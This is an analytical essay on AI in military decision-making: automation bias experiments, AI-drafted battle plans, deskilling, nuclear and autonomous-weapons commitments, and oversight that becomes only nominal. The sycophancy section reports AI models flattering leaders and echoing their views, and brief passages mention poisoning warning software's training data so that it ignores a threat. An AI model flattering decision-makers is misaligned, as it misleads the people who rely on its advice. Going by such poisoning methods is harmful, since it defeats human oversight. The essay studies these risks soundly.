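The program is right in about 85% of the disagreements, so the officer should usually defer to it. If the program were right only half the time overall, it would be right in 23% of the disagreements, and he should ignore it. Calling anyone biased requires knowing how accurate the advice is, and nobody knows that very well for forecasts of war.

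In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, most saw advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

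People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by about 3 percentage points.

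These differences are modest. The researchers counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the differences don't measure mistakes. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and people who are more or less guessing have little reason to stick to their answers.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers about half as often, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio.) In the easier rounds, where a careful look would have revealed the right answer, the civilians followed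 wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

The cadets also rightly responded to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Their opinions fit this pattern. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the civilians, many more agreed than disagreed.

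Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but concede that they can't prove it. Skill seems at least as likely an explanation. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice changed their answers less. Timing could also matter, since the two surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT came out between them.

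Recognizing aircraft is very different from advising a minister. A cadet could compare the wing with a chart, but a minister who reads a language model's assessment of an adversary's intentions has nothing similar to check its argument against and may not learn for years whether it was right. The aircraft-recognition results are more relevant to the junior staff who prepare what the minister reads.

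Too little trust in an automated system can be as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes*'s 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner as algorithm aversion because, by their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's own inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

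### The first option on the table

In both aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw any advice. When a headquarters uses AI to draft its plans, staff see the AI's proposal before they form their own, which exposes them to *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first figure or option they encounter.

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little. Professionals do this too. In experiments published in 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before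 choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one chose about five.

Anchoring differs from automation bias because it doesn't require any trust in the source. In a classic experiment, a number from a wheel of fortune swayed people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the UN, though they had no reason to think the number was informative. An officer could therefore be sceptical of an AI-drafted plan and still end up close to it. If the draft proposes a blockade, the staff may adjust where the ships go and never consider sending an envoy instead.

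Neither experiment involved software or war, so we can only guess how strongly anchoring would affect military planning. The effect might be weaker there because a plan comes with reasons that an officer can examine. It might be weaker still if a program produces ten different plans, unless all ten share an assumption that nobody notices.

### The experiments at Nellis

The US Air Force has had working planners use AI drafts, although it was mainly interested in speed and quality. In 2025 a Nellis Air Force Base unit hosted three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force said that in the first, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did.

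In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools wrote detailed plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI plans weren't completely viable and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather, a mistake that only a planner who knows the weapons well would catch.

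In the third experiment, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were usable, compared with 48% of the human planners'. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, describes seven software teams working with American, Canadian and British personnel. Some problems were routine, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift.

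The conditions of the experiment help explain the low human score. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and took them outside their normal training. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material beforehand, all of which the software retained, and had an hour to solve the problems. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

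The 97% figure also gives little evidence about whether the developers had fixed the weather problem. According to Henley, the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so human organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

People prepared the data, supplied the weather information, finished the AI's draft plans and made the final choice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from". A starting point can also anchor planners' thinking, and the published results don't show whether planners who began with an AI draft considered fewer alternatives than those who began without one.

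Nguyen's trust grew as she worked with the tools. That was reasonable given how well some of them did, but it is also how automation bias starts. If ten plans are each 97% likely to be usable and the errors are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one plan is bad (1 − 0.97^10), so someone has to check them. At two minutes a plan, a careful check of all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff in the second experiment needed to write three plans themselves. A commander who has every plan checked would therefore lose much of the tools' speed advantage.

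The Air Force has continued the series. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an exercise on joint planning by the Air Force and the Space Force had ended by early September.

### Losing practice

Checking an AI plan takes the same knowledge as writing one, and officers acquire that knowledge largely by writing plans. If software writes the plans, the next generation of officers may be less able to spot errors in a draft. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that these officers would also depend more on the software. For each additional practice round they had got right, participants were about one percentage point less likely to change their answer after AI advice.

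The best measurements of skill loss come from outside the armed forces. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients could explain some of the fall.

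Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display. This is a concern for planning staffs, whose work is nearly all mental.

Not every lost skill matters. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer does it better and manual corrections cause crashes. Similarly, Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters staff that produces information, but would largely preserve the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They warn that too small a staff could break down under the stress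 of combat.

Navy pilots launch often enough for engineers to know that the computer handles launches better than the pilot does. Governments decide on war too rarely to learn whether an AI adviser judges better than officials do, or to keep their own skills up through real cases. Historically, they have practiced through exercises, staff papers and smaller crises, which are the tasks officials might most readily hand to a chatbot.

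### Agreeing with the leader

A leader who consults AI may get her own assumptions back, presented as objective analysis. Researchers call the underlying behaviour *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The wording of a leader's question also reveals her view, so "Why will sanctions fail?" invites a different answer from "Will sanctions work?"

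Human advisers flattered leaders long before AI did, but a president who knows that a minister owes his career to her can discount his praise of her plan. She may see no reason to discount the same praise from an AI model, which has no career to protect, and so may treat its agreement as a second opinion.

The evidence on whether flattery by AI distorts decisions is mixed. A Stanford-led study in *Science* found sycophancy across popular AI assistants (reported in Fortune, 2026). People trusted and preferred chatbots that justified their convictions, even though those chatbots also distorted their judgment. If users like being flattered, companies have little commercial reason to stop it. The study covered advice that ordinary people seek from chatbots, and a government buying a model for its analysts might want something different.

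In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision in economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, flattering users and offering more considerations on the side they already favoured. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, a result that most of the experts surveyed had failed to predict. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Participants didn't prefer the more flattering versions. The advice moderated views more among people who used AI more often outside the experiment.

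Slanted advice could have this effect because people already know the arguments for their own side. Suppose a leader who favours a strike has thought of four reasons for it and one against. A flattering model lists six reasons for it and four against, including all of hers. She learns two new reasons for the strike and three against it, so the advice leaves her better informed about the other side even though it is biased towards her view.

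Conlon and Schwardmann give good reasons to doubt that AI will simply entrench whatever leaders believe. But their participants had no staff. A president's aides can rephrase a question until the AI gives an answer that suits her, or show her only the answers that do, so that she never sees the information in the others. Experienced leaders may also have heard most of the opposing arguments already, so the AI's flattery would matter more and its information less.

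A leader can use AI to persuade other people as well as herself. In an interview, a South Korean journalist asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson about politicians who display a chatbot's answer to lend authority to an argument. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She added that the sources a chatbot cites are not necessarily the ones that produced its answer. A reader can still look them up and see whether they support the answer, but this takes time.

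### The school in Minab

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled targeting decisions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they were concerned about AI taking a greater part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, early in Operation Epic Fury had made the debate more urgent.

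AI's general role in that campaign is fairly clear. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively, and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Before the war, 20 people in an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

AI's role in the strike on the school is disputed. Commanders used Maven in the war, but that does not establish that it proposed this target, or that an officer with more time would have rejected it. AI might have misidentified the building. An old database entry might have been wrong with no AI involved, or the pace of the campaign might have left reviewers too little time to notice the error. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which system or person nominated the building, how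 old the information was, and what the approving officer saw.

Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency, but an intelligence officer got its location wrong. The databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing caused a crisis between two nuclear powers, in which crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington.

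A strike on a school can have similar effects. It can turn opinion in neutral countries, make allies reluctant to lend their bases, and make it harder for the other side to accept a ceasefire. The officer approving the target is probably not thinking about this, and it is not really his job. AI increases the risk by increasing the number of targets struck, even if it makes each decision more accurate. If US forces had been right about 99.9% of the 13,000 targets they struck in Iran, the other 13 would still have been mistakes, and any one of them could have changed the politics of the war.

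### Whether governments still learn

After a disaster of this kind, a government is supposed to find out what went wrong and change how it works. Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI could weaken this ability, which they call *institutional learning*. Institutional learning requires a state to reflect on what it did and then reform its rules and procedures, so that the change outlasts the people involved. Their example is the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which concluded that military action in 2003 had not been a last resort. Officials later reviewed how information and advice moved through the government.

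Erskine and Davis connect this to restraint in going to war. Condemnation from other countries for an unjustified war can change a state's behaviour only if the state can examine its own decision. They consider learning necessary for restraint, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, since a state may examine its conduct and decide that it was right.

They expect AI to get in the way of learning through four changes:

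- *Disrupted deliberation.* New systems reroute information and cut across chains of command, and the old habits of review disappear with the old routes.
- *Obscured decisions.* Reviewers can see what a model recommended but not why.
- *Institutional automation bias.* Deference to the machine becomes part of the organisation's procedures.
- *Magnified conservatism.* Models learn from the past, so their analyses favour what states have done before.

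Automation bias also has an institutional form, which adds most to what the experiments on individuals show. In a weak version, many people each defer a little, and the effects accumulate as analysis moves up the hierarchy. In the stronger version, an organisation shortens the time for checking certain outputs, its members come to see the checks as redundant, and eventually it abolishes them. Even a sceptical newcomer would then have no opportunity to check. Something like this had happened with the US Patriot missile system by 2003, when failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the organisation's established practice had favoured the automated settings.

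The claim about obscured decisions is only partly convincing. Investigators can rerun a saved model with one fact changed, which they can't do with a minister. Erskine and Davis reply that a record of outputs gives only superficial access, because even developers struggle to explain how a model produced them. That is true, but ministers aren't always reliable about their own reasons either. The conservatism argument also looks weaker for current models than for the forecasting systems Erskine and Davis mainly have in mind. At Nellis, the best tool did well on problems unfamiliar to its human competitors.

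Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to learn whether the forecast was right. Between 2019 and 2021 an American special forces unit and its contractors built Raven Sentry, a system for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, which reportedly achieved about 70% accuracy. Its users could compare its predictions with what happened. If a government bombed the suspected attackers after each warning, it would see few attacks and could not tell whether the warnings had been right. A first strike based on an AI forecast would likewise destroy much of the evidence needed to evaluate the forecast.

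Erskine and Davis offer their argument as a hypothesis for others to test and don't describe a state that AI has already damaged in this way. One could look for signs of such damage by checking whether ministries that adopt AI still review their failures and whether those reviews still lead to changes.

### Control in name only

All these effects can leave a person with *nominal control*, meaning that she formally decides but lacks the time, information or capacity to judge. A human in the loop may have no more than this, which is why Kahn says the phrase "human in the loop" can create a false sense of security.

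It is hard to tell from outside when human control is only nominal. When an interviewer asked Bryson how anyone could know whether a president was in control or simply endorsing a machine's conclusion, she said there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account. Even well-known examples are contested. Early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

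Some signs are nevertheless observable, at least to an inspector with access to the records:

- People approve recommendations faster than they could have read the evidence.
- They almost never reject or amend one.
- They see a summary and a score, and cannot open the reports underneath.
- Rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification, while accepting it requires one click.
- Asked why they agreed, they repeat the system's explanation and cannot name an alternative they considered or a fact that would have changed their minds.
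- The work stops when the system is down, because nobody can do it any other way.

The rejection rate is the easiest to measure. Suppose 3% of a system's plans are unusable, as with the best tool at Nellis, and an officer has approved 200 in a row. The chance that all 200 were good is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%, so she has almost certainly approved at least one bad plan. But an inspector needs to know the error rate to do this calculation. Without it, a long run of approvals could equally mean that the system is excellent.

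Taking a long time over a decision is also weak evidence of real human control. A minister can spend a whole morning on a recommendation and still have no way to judge it if everything she reads comes from the system that made it. Control was sometimes nominal before AI too, since ministers have long signed papers they hadn't had time to read. But the officials who wrote those papers could usually have told an inspector what they had left out.

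## Which security decisions states have reserved for humans

Governments agree most widely that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They agree less about other weapons, and hardly any have accepted a rule on what AI may contribute to a decision to start a war.

### Nuclear launch

In narrow nuclear commitments, states pledge only that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Broad commitments also cover the work that informs this decision and the steps that carry it out.

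France, the United Kingdom and the United States chose the broad form in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The US nuclear planning guidance of 2024, which Erskine and Miller quote, keeps a human in the loop when a president decides to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress then put a weaker version into the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

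When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed to a narrow commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Six months earlier, a US official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge, so Xi's agreement was a diplomatic gain. But the two leaders signed no treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

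| Commitment | Who made it | Status | What it reserves for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of 2022 | France, UK, US | Pledge | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Planning guidance of 2024 | US executive | Policy that a later administration can change | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use |
| Lima statement of 2024 | US and Chinese presidents | Pledge | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
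| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | Law, but only a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out the president's decision |
| Resolution 80/23 of 2025 | UN General Assembly | Not legally binding | Control and oversight of the whole command system |

The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 for and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, although it quotes a pledge they had made. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States also voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

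*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports the reasons these governments gave. The three Western states objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few risks and ignored differences in how these states run their systems. Mennesson and Harjani suspect the nuclear powers also wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems likely, since a government can interpret its own pledge as it pleases but has less freedom to reinterpret a demand from 118 other states.

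### What a human launch decision leaves open

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace him with an AI system and still keep Biden and Xi's promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broad form of the commitment would probably rule this out, because it also covers work critical to informing that decision. However, the government could still comply by keeping an officer who simply forwarded the software's conclusion.

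A calculation shows how much depends on this job. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, then a million days will bring one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm means roughly a 1% chance of attack. If tension is so high that an attack comes on one day in a thousand, the same alarm means about a 91% chance:

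0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

When an alarm warns of an attack, someone has to judge how likely an attack was before it sounded. If software makes that estimate, it may largely determine whether the president believes the attack is real, even though only the president can order a launch. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an adversary might tamper with such software's training data to make it ignore a particular threat.

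Under the narrow pledge, AI could also draw up and rank every nuclear strike plan the president sees. The broad pledge requires some human involvement in this work, but it does not define its term "critical" or specify how much involvement is enough, so nominal control might satisfy it.

AI could also affect a nuclear decision without being part of the command system. Erskine and Miller point out that better surveillance may make mobile missiles easier to find, and better ocean sensors may do the same for submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to use them early. None of the pledges on human control addresses this risk.

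### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement concerns what the design allows, and "appropriate" might mean approving every shot or only deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does. US diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible.

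For some weapons, the directive also requires senior officials to conduct a review before development and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and they protect bases or crewed ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. These exemptions make military sense, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but they also cover the kind of automated self-defence that could start a war by accident.

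The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that advises a commander or a president, however much that software affects the decision.

The directive is department policy, so it binds the armed forces, but a secretary can rewrite it. Since the defence act for 2024, Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days. OpenAI still cited the 2023 version in February 2026, when it published part of its agreement to supply the department with AI. The agreement ruled out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. Unlike Anthropic's ban, this restriction could weaken if the department changed its policy.

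### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*, support has grown for a two-tier arrangement in which states would ban autonomous weapons that no one can use lawfully and regulate the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

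Most states seem to want such rules. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a large majority for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. A smaller but still large group favoured a binding agreement midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. However, the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

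*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed during the week of the conference. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

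Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, which may have influenced his account of who was to blame. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the outcome, describing a softened agreement without the binding commitment Guterres had sought. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

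States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban and would probably stay out of a new treaty too. Even if they all joined, the treaty would cover weapons that select and attack targets, but not a program whose advice persuaded a cabinet to go to war.

### Military AI beyond weapons

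Other diplomatic efforts have a wider scope but make weaker demands. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. A US-led political declaration followed, and 51 countries had signed it by November. Erskine and Miller criticise it for treating military AI almost entirely as a matter of weapons and the law on conduct in war. An early draft of the declaration included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the signed version left it out.

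The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, came closer to addressing the decision to go to war. In its *Blueprint for Action*, 61 states acknowledged that AI could cause miscalculation and lower the threshold of conflict. They mentioned the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force, and used the broad form of the nuclear commitment. The blueprint is not binding, and China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

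In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. He reported in mid-2025. The Assembly then passed a successor, resolution 80/58, which called for three days of discussion among member states. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the committee vote was 166 to 5. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

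The discussion took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Governments and private organisations gave their views in an "informal exchange", and the official product was to be a summary for the General Assembly. That is a modest result after two resolutions, but it was the first UN meeting at which governments could discuss AI that advises leaders as well as AI that fires weapons.

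### What the main powers want

The United States accepts human control as its own policy but increasingly resists international rules about it. The Trump administration sees AI as a race that America must win and expects even mild international limits to lead to stricter ones. It could also point out that the US directive on autonomous weapons is more detailed than anything most treaty supporters have published about their own forces.

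Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. It has been consistent, resisting new rules on autonomous weapons and voting against both 2025 resolutions on AI. But existing law gives little guidance on how much of a decision a machine may make.

China's position is less clear. In papers for the Geneva talks, it has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, are indiscriminate and can evolve on their own. Few armies would want a weapon with all these features, so the ban would barely restrict China. On nuclear weapons, it has given Washington the narrow pledge but abstained on the UN's broader demand.

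The states pressing for binding rules include Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand. They argue that states will not keep to voluntary principles in a war and should agree on limits before the weapons become common. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Few of these states are leading developers of such weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it helps to explain why they have not persuaded the leading developers.

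### The missing rule on going to war

Erskine and Miller find that states have rarely even negotiated over limits on AI in decisions to start a war. They offer several explanations. Diplomats and scholars have concentrated on how armies fight. Decision-support software does not look dangerous, because it does not fire weapons and a similar program might help a company plan its budget. Regulators associate harm with weapons, although advice that leads to a war can lead to thousands of strikes. Governments also deliberate about war in secret and guard their right to do so. No one has documented a war that began on a machine's advice, so the problem is easy to put off.

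One can object that the law already regulates the resort to force. The UN Charter prohibits aggression whether a general or a program gave the bad advice, and some constitutions require parliament to approve the use of force. A state that attacked a neighbour because its software wrongly predicted an invasion would still have broken the law.

This is true, but the Charter sets almost no rules for how a government must reach its decision. The law on the conduct of war does set such rules, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and states to review new weapons for legality. Lawyers can apply both duties to a targeting program. No treaty requires a cabinet to verify the intelligence behind a decision on war, or to review the software that produced it. The gap that Erskine and Miller describe is therefore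 older than AI. In 2003, no international rule required Britain to test its claims about Iraqi weapons before it joined the invasion.

In an article in Erskine and Miller's collection, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines wars that begin by mistake because an autonomous system was flawed, someone had poisoned its data, or it was competing with another such system. She asks how much care a state must have taken to avoid responsibility under international law. A standard of care would also suit systems that support human decisions. A government that had tested its warning software and sought other evidence would be in a better position than one that had done neither. However, a state could also use careful paperwork to excuse an unlawful war.

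Erskine and Miller also suggest that regulators consider technology companies, which supply the models and are easier to regulate than a cabinet's private discussions. Regulators could require these companies to disclose how their models behave in simulated crises, though this would not show how much weight a prime minister gave to a model's answer.

### Whether anyone could check

Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under the New START treaty American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors can't check software this way, because two command systems may look identical from outside even if only one waits for an officer's approval. The difference might be a single setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors left. To check it, inspectors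 would need access to one of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy attack it.

In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make sure that it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one in which officers in a bunker would make the final decision. The American public learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War. Even a foreign government that knew of it at the time would have found it very hard to tell which version the Soviets had built.

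Decision support is even harder to check. An inspector could in principle find an approval button, but a promise that leaders will use their own judgment concerns what happens in their minds. Checking that promise would require a full record of their deliberations, which no government will give a rival.

A state may keep an unverified promise for its own reasons, so sceptics go too far when they conclude that such promises are worthless. Leaders do not want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, and this probably does more than any pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard for warning and assessment, where a government may see an advantage in more automation. Unverified promises have been broken before, as when the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological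 weapons programme in history.

Some proposals for the United States and China avoid the problem by covering behaviour that others can see. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement that stopped American and Soviet warships from harassing each other at sea. They also suggested marking such vehicles and keeping them out of agreed sensitive areas. A rival wouldn't need to inspect a drone boat's code to see whether it had entered one. Such rules would help most with automated self-defence and would do very little about software that advises leaders.

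Others have looked for agreement on which uses of AI in national security are acceptable. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese author to consider what their countries could do. A sensible next step would be for Beijing to adopt the broad nuclear commitment, and for both governments to explain which actions they regard as "critical". Each government would then have told its own officers what the rule was, and an officer ordered to remove a safeguard would know that the order broke a public promise, even though neither government could verify the other's explanation.

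### Whether these rules treat AI as a tool

States have clearly reserved responsibility for humans. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed on guiding principles, one of which, as SIPRI quotes it, is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The American directive likewise assigns its duties to commanders, operators and officials. None of the texts assigns a duty to a machine or provides for blaming one.

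The nuclear texts also reflect a worry that a machine could make decisions in place of people, a worry that would make little sense about an ordinary tool such as a missile. For this reason, the General Assembly asked governments to promise that their command systems will not autonomously initiate decisions. The request treats AI as a possible actor in the causal sense, and perhaps in the goal-directed sense, while leaving all responsibility with people.

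Most governments expect AI to influence the moment when someone launches or fires, and the narrow nuclear pledge and the weapons talks concentrate on that moment. This focus suits a tool that carries out a decision once it has been made, but its weakness is that it suits a system like Maven less well, because Maven does its work before the decision. The preamble to resolution 80/23 comes closer to the way AI would affect a leader, since it expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", but no government with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution.

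## How human oversight can be more than a formality

A government can keep a promise of human control by having someone sign whatever the software produces. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may then be "ornamental". For oversight to mean more than a signature, the people responsible need:

- knowledge of how people and software selected the information in front of them;
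- time to judge it;
- an independent source to check it against;
- authority to refuse;
- someone who answers for the result.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, had all five to some degree. By his later account, he knew that the satellite system was new and imperfect, he had several minutes to think, and radar operators told him they saw no missiles. His post allowed him to report the alarm as false, although his instructions were to go by the computer. Afterwards his superiors questioned him and reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook. The radar operators' report was useful only because they were not reading the same satellite data, and Petrov's doubts mattered only because he was not obliged to forward every alarm.

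### Knowing what the software left out

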